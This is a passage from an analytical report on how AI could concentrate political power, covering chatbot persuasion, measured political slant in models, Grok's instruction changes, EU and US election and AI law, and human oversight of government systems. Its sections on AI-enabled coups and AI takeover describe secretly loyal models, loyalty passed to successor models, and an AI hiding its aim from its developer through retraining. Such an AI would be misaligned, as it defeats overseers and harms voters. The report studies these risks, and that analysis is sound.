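Party A wins by 6,000 votes, although the assistant had only a quarter of the campaign chatbots' effect on each person. Party B would have to win over another 3,000 people to tie, which would take 75,000 more conversations. At Vector's reply rate of about 1.2 per cent, the party would have to send about 6.4 million texts to an electorate of one million.

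Party B might not know it was at a disadvantage, because an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a one-point effect by the usual statistical standards.

The slant would cancel out if a second assistant with as many users favoured party B by the same amount, so it matters most if the leading assistants lean the same way. It would also have no effect on the result if people ignored it, and nobody has yet measured how much the slant in everyday answers changes votes.

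### How far do leading chatbots lean?

Most studies find that chatbots lean left, but the result depends on the method. The most common method is to give a model a political questionnaire. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) put 67 policy questions from a Swiss voter guide to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models clustered on the centre-left.

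He then had eight leading models read the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and vote on them. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the Social Democrats 22 points less.

Barmettler concludes that questionnaires don't predict how a model will judge a concrete proposal. That is a good reason to distrust them, but the questionnaire also allowed four answers, while the referendums allowed only yes or no. The models may also have seen the referendum results in training, which would help explain why GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 47 of the 48 votes.

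Grok voted no in 45 of the referendums and was about as likely to reject progressive proposals as conservative ones. If voters took such advice, they would help whoever was defending the existing law, even though the advice would look balanced on a left-right score.

Another method is to ask people how slanted the answers seem. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) presents 180,126 judgements by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

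This method tests the kind of answers that users read, but it measures only how slanted they look. When the evidence favours one side, an accurate answer can look more slanted than one that leaves the evidence out. The topics in this study were mostly questions of values, so the problem is smaller here but still present.

In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) studied errors instead, so they did not have to define a neutral answer. They asked four models questions about 21,727 American news articles, identified statements that the articles did not support and classified each statement's political leaning. In some models, greater uncertainty was associated with errors that leaned further left. This result depends on the classification program, which could itself be politically biased.

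Agreement between chatbots does not prove that their political judgments are sound. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) asked five chatbot versions from the Claude, Gemini and Mistral families to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days before the 2026 midterms. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with average scores of 2.65 for Obama, 2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. When two different versions rated the same action on the same day, their scores had opposite signs only about 4 per cent of the time.

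The chatbots may share a political slant, or they may have drawn similar conclusions from the same evidence. Vasilyev chose the actions with Claude's help, and that choice could also have affected the averages. He measured whether the judgements were stable and did not try to explain why the Trump administrations scored so badly. Whatever its cause, the consistency matters for an election because a voter who doubted one chatbot's answer and asked another would usually get the same verdict.

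### The slant can depend on who is asking

Developers test their own models for political bias. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic compares answers to paired prompts from opposite sides. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) points out that these tests vary the question but not the person asking. In his experiment, scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity through small talk, asked about politics, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. He ran 7,500 such conversations with six systems.

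On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and shifted it towards the user's view, whatever that view was. Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time, without adopting their view, and almost never answered anyone else. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. All six models agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, which shows that they could adapt to a user's opinion. Timoneda concludes that their restraint on politics is a policy.

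A chatbot that agrees with everybody may harden people's opinions but does not push the electorate in one direction, whereas one that agrees with only one side can do so even if its average answer is near the centre. A single bias score could therefore fail to distinguish between the two.

### What owners have changed

The clearest cases of a company changing its chatbot's politics involve Grok, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began publishing the instructions. In July the company instructed Grok not to avoid making politically incorrect claims that it could support. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

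These changes were so crude that users noticed at once, but smaller ones are harder to see. Timoneda compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3 and found that the newer version no longer accommodated liberals on abortion but still accommodated conservatives. He reports that its average position stayed about the same, so a simple bias score would not have shown the change. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found that seven of eight models leaned left and that Grok leaned slightly right, though by an amount that could be chance.

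Three of the services in Vasilyev's study changed during the month, with little or no sign on screen. Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later cutoff date for its training data on six days, and its judgements shifted on exactly those days. Mistral's answers changed when the company replaced its chat interface. Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor.

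Neither study shows that a company intended a political effect. A routine update can shift a chatbot's judgements by accident, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the training, the instructions or a filter caused the shift, so a company could easily deny that a change was deliberate.

### What a developer would have to control

A developer would need three things to gain power by slanting its model's answers: a large share of voters as users, control over the answers, and a slant too small to drive people away. The first two conditions are nearly met. Timoneda cites company figures of more than 900 million monthly users each for OpenAI and Google. One edit to an assistant's instructions can affect all of its users, whereas a newspaper owner relies on editors and reporters, who might object.

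Competition is the most obvious obstacle, because a company that leaned openly towards one party would risk losing customers. In the survey of 10,007 Americans, telling models to be neutral made their answers look less slanted, especially to Republicans, and users were more satisfied with those answers. Andrew Hall, a political scientist who worked on the survey, describes two possible futures in *AI's Political Architecture*. Competing models might offer different, well-informed political views, or a few billionaires might control what people read.

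Competition between AI companies protects voters less if their models share the same slant. Barmettler compared the leading models of 19 families and found that their questionnaire answers agreed with one another more closely (92.3 per cent) than those of Swiss politicians within a single party (88.6 per cent). A voter who switched assistant might notice little difference. The companies are rivals, so they probably didn't plan this similarity. It could still favour one party, but it would not give any one company power over the result.

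To gain power over government, a developer would need its systems in many departments, and officials who could no longer work without them. Palantir's technology chief said in 2021 that the American software company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, doubts that the law can restrain such companies. They can move across borders more easily than regulators can. Governments are also their customers, and may not want to reveal how the systems they buy work.

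His more radical claim is that autonomous AI will escape the law altogether, because software is not a legal person and a court cannot call its acts legal or illegal. Albania's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar gap fairly easily by holding that the public body remains responsible for whatever it does with AI. The argument about customers is more worrying, because a ministry that cannot pay benefits without a company's software has a strong reason not to take that company to court.

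### A governing party that needs fewer people

A governing party already has formal authority, but to gain lasting control it would have to choose the instructions for the AI systems that officials, police and soldiers use, and weaken the institutions that could remove it. In an essay on AI in government on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders describe a milder shift of power in parliaments. If legislators' offices use AI mainly to put the party leadership's policies into legal language, the legislators give up power to the leaders.

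*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Such a group has always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, warn the public or change sides. If AI systems could do their work and obeyed only the group's leader, the group would no longer need their cooperation.

For example, if an unlawful order has to pass through 20 officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking or leaking it, the chance that it gets through is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If AI that always obeys replaces 18 of them, the chance rises to 81 per cent (0.9²).

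Developers could instead train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, perhaps more reliably than frightened officials would. But 18 copies of one model would not decide independently. If someone can remove the instruction that makes one copy refuse, all 18 will obey, just as a slant in a popular assistant affects every copy at once.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also warn that someone at an AI developer could secretly make a model loyal to one person or group. Once the armed forces and ministries had adopted the model, that person or group would have influence in all of them without holding any office. If the model helped to design its successors, it might pass the loyalty on to them. Either a company executive or a president could gain power this way, and a governing party could be the victim.

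For now, a ruling party is constrained because it still needs people for most of this work and usually buys its AI from companies it doesn't own. Courts, opposition parties and rival agencies can also resist it. But the party can put pressure on the AI companies. The Trump administration wants AI to be "free from ideological bias", but *AI's Political Architecture* points out that the administration has not explained how to define or measure bias. A government that could decide case by case what counted as bias would have some control over the answers voters get from AI.

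### The AI system itself

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems already act as a fourth holder of power in society, beside people, the state and businesses. In their view, AI shapes what happens as institutions do, because it screens job applicants, decides on loans and selects what people read with little human involvement. They do not claim that these systems are conscious or want anything.

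An AI system's influence over voters and governments doesn't show that the AI itself gains power. If a company can change the system whenever it wants, the company holds the power. If nobody understands the system well enough to change it, people may have lost control without the AI gaining any, as in cases of gradual disempowerment.

For AI to gain power in the fuller sense, its copies would need to share a stable aim across millions of separate conversations. The AI would also have to persuade officials to rely on it, hide the aim from its developer, and keep the aim through retraining and replacement, which currently happen often. Rival companies' models might expose it.

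A human coup could remove some of the obstacles to an AI takeover. People who used AI to seize a state would have to trust it with weapons, surveillance and administration, and they would have got rid of the officials who might have noticed something was wrong. If the system had aims of its own, they would struggle to resist it.

### Do cheap and open models spread the power?

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI need not concentrate power, because it strengthens whoever uses it, including people who want more democracy. A legislator with a trustworthy AI tool could turn her principles into a bill without relying on a lobbyist's draft. A small party could use AI for research, translation and replies to voters, which only large parties could once afford.

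The persuasion experiments support part of this case, since extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. At the rate those experiments found, training a rival's model with a hundred times as much computation would add only about 3 points to an effect of about 9 points. Challengers may also gain more than incumbents from a good chatbot, because voters know less about challengers.

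But a party also needs people to talk to. Having ten times as many conversations would help the large party far more than having a model that is a third more persuasive. A freely available model doesn't provide voters' phone numbers, volunteers to follow up on replies or an audience that already trusts the party. Team Mirai won a single seat in Japan in 2025, but that result cannot show how much AI contributed.

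A company can also cut off access to its model, as OpenAI did to the candidate in Cheyenne when it shut down the first version of VIC. It can't withdraw a model that a party has downloaded, which is the best argument for open models. But this also helps anyone who wants to run a covert campaign.

Studies disagree on whether open models differ politically from closed ones. Barmettler found no difference between their political positions, but *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models were markedly more progressive than open ones on cultural questions. Either way, a party can retrain an open model to argue for its own programme.

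The case for open models is weakest for the newest systems, because a developer has its best model before anyone else and can use it without the restrictions it places on customers. A model one generation ahead may be only a few points more persuasive. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry more about exclusive access to AI that is good at planning, hacking or designing weapons, because even a short lead in those areas might let someone take power before others caught up.

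## What do laws and safeguards prevent?

European Union (EU) law lets campaigns use chatbots to persuade voters, subject to rules on labelling, personal data and, from December 2027, risk management. The rules are looser for general assistants, which far more people use. Government offices may let AI draft nearly all their decisions. EU law will require human oversight for sensitive work such as deciding on benefits, but public authorities have until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line. Most US states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, according to CBS News.

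### A campaign chatbot in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political ads in EU, national and local campaigns to carry a clear label showing who paid, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The regulation covers ads in any medium, wherever the sponsor is based, as the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) notes. If a party in an EU country texted voters with a chatbot like those in the US midterms, the regulation would probably cover the messages.

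The party may use personal data to target online ads only if voters supplied the data themselves and explicitly agreed to this use. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. These limits protect privacy but would hardly weaken the chatbot. Personal data added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments, and voters who reply tell the chatbot what they think anyway.

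The second set of rules is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments in July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but left most of its transparency duties in place, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

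In a CBS News test, a chatbot for a mock Trump campaign introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team". It called itself a digital assistant only when the reporter asked whether it was a campaign worker. An EU regulator would probably object, since a voter could easily take an "agent" for a person. But a clear notice that the chatbot was AI would not remove the persuasion effect. Participants in the US experiment in *Nature* knew they were talking with AI, yet conversations about policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump, CBS News reported.

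Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned some manipulation outright. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions, all of which must be met. Someone must sell or use an AI system that works below people's awareness, manipulates them on purpose or deceives them. The system must seriously impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

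If the party's chatbot falsely tells a pensioner that a rival plans to cut her pension, and she changes her vote, the first conditions may well be met. The last condition is much harder to meet, because the Commission's guidelines describe harm as financial, physical or psychological, and a vote cast on false information isn't clearly any of these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting could affect people significantly without causing significant harm. If the false claim was a model's mistake, the guidelines exempt it as long as the provider warned users that such mistakes happen. The European Partnership for Democracy, a non-profit, complains that the guidelines contain no concrete examples about elections.

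### High risk, but legal

The AI Act puts systems meant to influence votes in its "high-risk" category. Companies may sell such systems but must assess and reduce the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a chatbot that tries to win voters over to a candidate or policy as high-risk, regardless of who uses it or whether it succeeds. The draft calls political influence a legitimate activity, so the rules concern the product's safety and reliability, and a chatbot could meet them without becoming less persuasive.

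The draft makes a large exception for AI that writes slogans and messages for party staff to review and send, because such AI doesn't deal with voters directly. In Hackenburg's experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people only 2.9 points further than a 200-word message by the same model. A party could therefore keep most of the effect and avoid the high-risk rules by having a volunteer approve each message.

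These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, postponed them until 2 December 2027, too late for the French presidential election in April 2027. A campaign chatbot on the market by December 2027 will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors update their chatbots often, and regulators will have to decide which updates are significant enough to end the exemption.

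### A general assistant that recommends a candidate

When a voter asks ChatGPT whom to vote for, the answer isn't a political ad if no campaign paid for it. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on what its provider intended it to be used for. Under the Commission's draft, an app that asks for a voter's opinions and names the closest party is high-risk, but a general chatbot isn't if it offers only neutral information or clearly says that it cannot give voting advice.

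In autumn 2026, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in the Princeton researchers' one-question test, but it usually did in the Yale conversations once people had shared their views. The draft guidelines exempt chatbots with "sufficient safeguards" but don't say how reliably a chatbot must refuse. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that a chatbot without such a safeguard can count as a voting-advice tool, but the group wants the Commission to say so plainly. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026. If they base the test on a chatbot's first answer, most assistants will probably pass, but a test of whole conversations would catch many recommendations.

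Even the stricter test would not cover an assistant that never recommends anyone but describes every issue with a slight slant, because the draft excludes systems that are merely capable of influencing votes. A user probably won't notice the slant, though she can recognise and reject the open recommendations that the high-risk rules do cover.

The July amendments make it easier to investigate a politically slanted assistant. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises assistants whose developer also built the underlying model. It can now order a company to explain its system, give access to it, keep data and admit inspectors, and it can appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses, the Office can fine it up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Investigators with such access could compare an assistant before and after an update, which outside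 researchers can rarely do. But they can use this access only to find breaches of the AI Act, and a political slant is not in itself a breach. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections, including those from AI built into them. It could apply to a slanted assistant, but only if the Commission has designated the service as one of the largest.

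### Disclosure and free speech in the United States

Since July 2019, California has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. A campaign that discloses it is using a bot does not break this law. The law defines a bot as an automated online account, so it might not cover text messages.

Some campaigns disclose their chatbots voluntarily. Ace Parsi, the candidate in West Virginia, told CBS News that his campaign does so at the start of each conversation. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political described a woman who knew she was talking with a "digital assistant" and, after more than half an hour, told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. Campaigns can receive full transcripts of these conversations, so a notice that says only "this is AI" doesn't tell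 voters that people may read every word.

By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had laws on deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) in elections. These laws don't usually apply to a chatbot that argues in text without impersonating anyone. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two such laws in California after the maker of a Kamala Harris parody video and other plaintiffs challenged them. He found that one violated the constitutional right to free speech, and that the other, which required platforms to remove or label certain deepfakes, conflicted with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

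Requiring campaigns to disclose their chatbots would restrict speech much less than banning deceptive videos. The Supreme Court has struck down some disclosure rules and upheld others. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. In *Citizens United* (2010), it freed companies to spend money on elections but upheld a requirement that political ads name their sponsor. A campaign's text already comes from a known sponsor, so a short notice about AI seems closer to the second case. A limit on how persuasive a chatbot may be would be much harder to defend, because persuasion is the purpose of political speech.

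It is less clear whether an AI assistant's own answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they do. The case, a lawsuit against the company Character.AI over a teenager's death, was still at an early stage.

### What the developers forbid

AI companies have stricter rules on campaigning than most governments, at least on paper. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic banned all campaign content until August 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt elections or target voters. It did so because the broader ban had also blocked policy research and civic education. A texting service that gives each voter a score from 0 to 100 would seem to break both companies' rules. But a vendor that runs an openly available model on its own computers doesn't need either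 company's permission.

In late 2026, companies relied on refusals and links to official information as safeguards in their own assistants. A company can drop these measures at any time. About a week after the vote, ChatGPT no longer cited official voting information in the Princeton test. No election law required OpenAI to disclose whether it had removed a safeguard.

These policies therefore restrain customers more than the companies themselves. A developer can enforce its ban on campaigning and still slant its own assistant's answers. Abiri similarly argues that a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what users may post, can make decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify a company having so much power over public debate.

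### An office that nearly always follows its AI

The invented benefits office, where 20 caseworkers review AI drafts for 60,000 claims a year, is an example of the second route. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. National law can allow such decisions if it provides safeguards. The office might also argue that its decisions aren't solely automated because a caseworker signs each one.

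The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it when they accept or refuse customers. By the same reasoning, the AI's draft could itself be an automated decision if caseworkers rarely depart from it.

But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that. If 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong, perfect reviewers would accept 57,000 of the 60,000, or 95 per cent. If the actual reviewers accepted 99 per cent, they could have corrected at most 600 of the 3,000 wrong drafts. A court can work this out only if somebody knows how many drafts are wrong, which requires people to decide a sample of claims by hand.

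The AI Act is stricter about human sign-off. It lists deciding who gets essential public benefits as a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft guidelines say that adding a human does not change that. A supplier also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts, because regulators would assess the parts together. A system can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people.

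The weakness is the timetable, because existing systems used by public authorities do not have to comply until 2 August 2030. If the office had switched its system on in August 2025, it would have used it for five years by then, and on the earlier figures, only 12 people would still know how to decide a claim by hand.

The list of high-risk uses also has large gaps. It is exhaustive, according to the draft guidelines, and it omits public procurement. The high-risk rules would therefore not cover the town's system for awarding bus contracts, or a chatbot that advises a cabinet or drafts its laws. The list does include AI that helps judges apply the law, as well as uses that directly affect individuals, such as exams, job applications, border checks and benefits.

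### Does human oversight work?

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. Its supplier must enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, and the office must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements don't guarantee that overseers will notice a wrong draft in the 30 minutes they have for each claim.

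Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that requiring oversight can make matters worse, because it lets agencies feel justified in adopting flawed systems and blame the caseworker when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, test whether their form of oversight works, and submit the evidence for public approval before they use the algorithm.

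Later experiments partly support his pessimism. In 2025 the Commission's own Joint Research Centre reported that 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, making hiring or lending decisions with AI advice, were about as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. But Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands with about 2,850 people, nearly half of them civil servants, who followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. The West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less than half as often as members of the public did, which suggests that some reviewers do much better than others.

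These results support Green's demand for testing more strongly than they support his doubts about oversight in general. The benefits office could test its caseworkers cheaply by slipping 100 drafts with known errors among the real ones each year and counting how many they catch. It would remove the rest before they reached anyone. If the caseworkers caught 80, the office could estimate their success rate at between about 72 and 88 per cent. If they caught 20, it could no longer claim that its reviewers protect claimants. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, because caseworkers may spot a wrong date of birth but miss a misread medical report.

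Albania's Constitutional Court instead held that officials cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid responsibility, Radio Nacional reported. The ruling gives a minister a reason to care whether reviews work. But it is unfair to a caseworker who has to review 3,000 drafts a year, unless whoever set her workload is also held responsible.

### Other safeguards

Human oversight is meant to catch mistakes in individual decisions. Other safeguards are meant to keep a government office able to work without AI, or to let outsiders challenge its decisions.

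| Safeguard | Issue it mainly addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are talking with AI | Legitimacy | The persuasion effect remains |
| Human oversight | Legitimacy | Reviewers may miss errors or lose the skill to find them |
| Staff who can still decide by hand | Dependence | Who chooses the system's criteria |
| Expiry date for the delegated power | Dependence and legitimacy | Renewal may become automatic |
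| Published reasons | Legitimacy | The reasons may not explain the decision |
| Appeal to a person | Legitimacy | Most people may never appeal |
| Independent audit | Concentrated influence | Somebody else must act on the findings |

With an expiry date, a law allowing the office to use AI lapses after, say, five years unless parliament renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the law, whereas opponents of an ordinary law have to win one to repeal it. The US Congress attached expiry dates to some surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It renewed several repeatedly, but three lapsed in 2020 when the two chambers couldn't agree. Letting the benefits office's law lapse after five years would create a backlog of about 84,000 claims, so members of parliament would probably renew it whatever they thought of the system. They could realistically let it lapse only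 if the office had kept enough trained staff, or if the law gave it a year or two to train them.

Published reasons help claimants judge whether a decision was justified. Abiri suggests short, plain-language letters for serious decisions, and public rulebooks with a stable record of every change. A record of changes would also help in monitoring AI persuasion, since three of the chat services in Vasilyev's study changed within a month with little or no sign on screen. The letters are easier to fake, because a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any refusal, including one caused by a data error. The office making the decision would need to record which facts and rules its system actually used, and a claimant would need someone to check the letter against that record.

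In principle, an appeal gives a claimant a person who can review the system's decision. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1,500 claims a year and one in five of the claimants appeals. Even if every appeal succeeds, 1,200 people still go without money they are owed. The office should therefore check other files for the same error whenever an appeal succeeds. It also needs staff who can decide a claim without the system's draft, so the right of appeal weakens as experienced staff leave.

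Two caseworkers who recheck a random sample would preserve part of that skill, but their manager can reassign them when a backlog builds up. An outside auditor with a legal right to the files is harder to remove. But an audit may never happen if companies decide for themselves whether they need one. New York City has required yearly bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found published audits from only 18. The law lets employers judge whether a tool influences their decisions enough to require an audit, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it.

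An auditor could ask a general assistant the same questions from accounts with different political histories, before and after each update. The AI Office can already appoint auditors, but it could order a change only if a political slant broke some rule. Such a rule would be hard to write, because whoever defines a neutral answer gains influence over what millions of voters read. A duty to publish the audit results would avoid that problem, because it would leave the response to voters and rival companies and create no official standard of neutrality for a governing party to skew in its favour.
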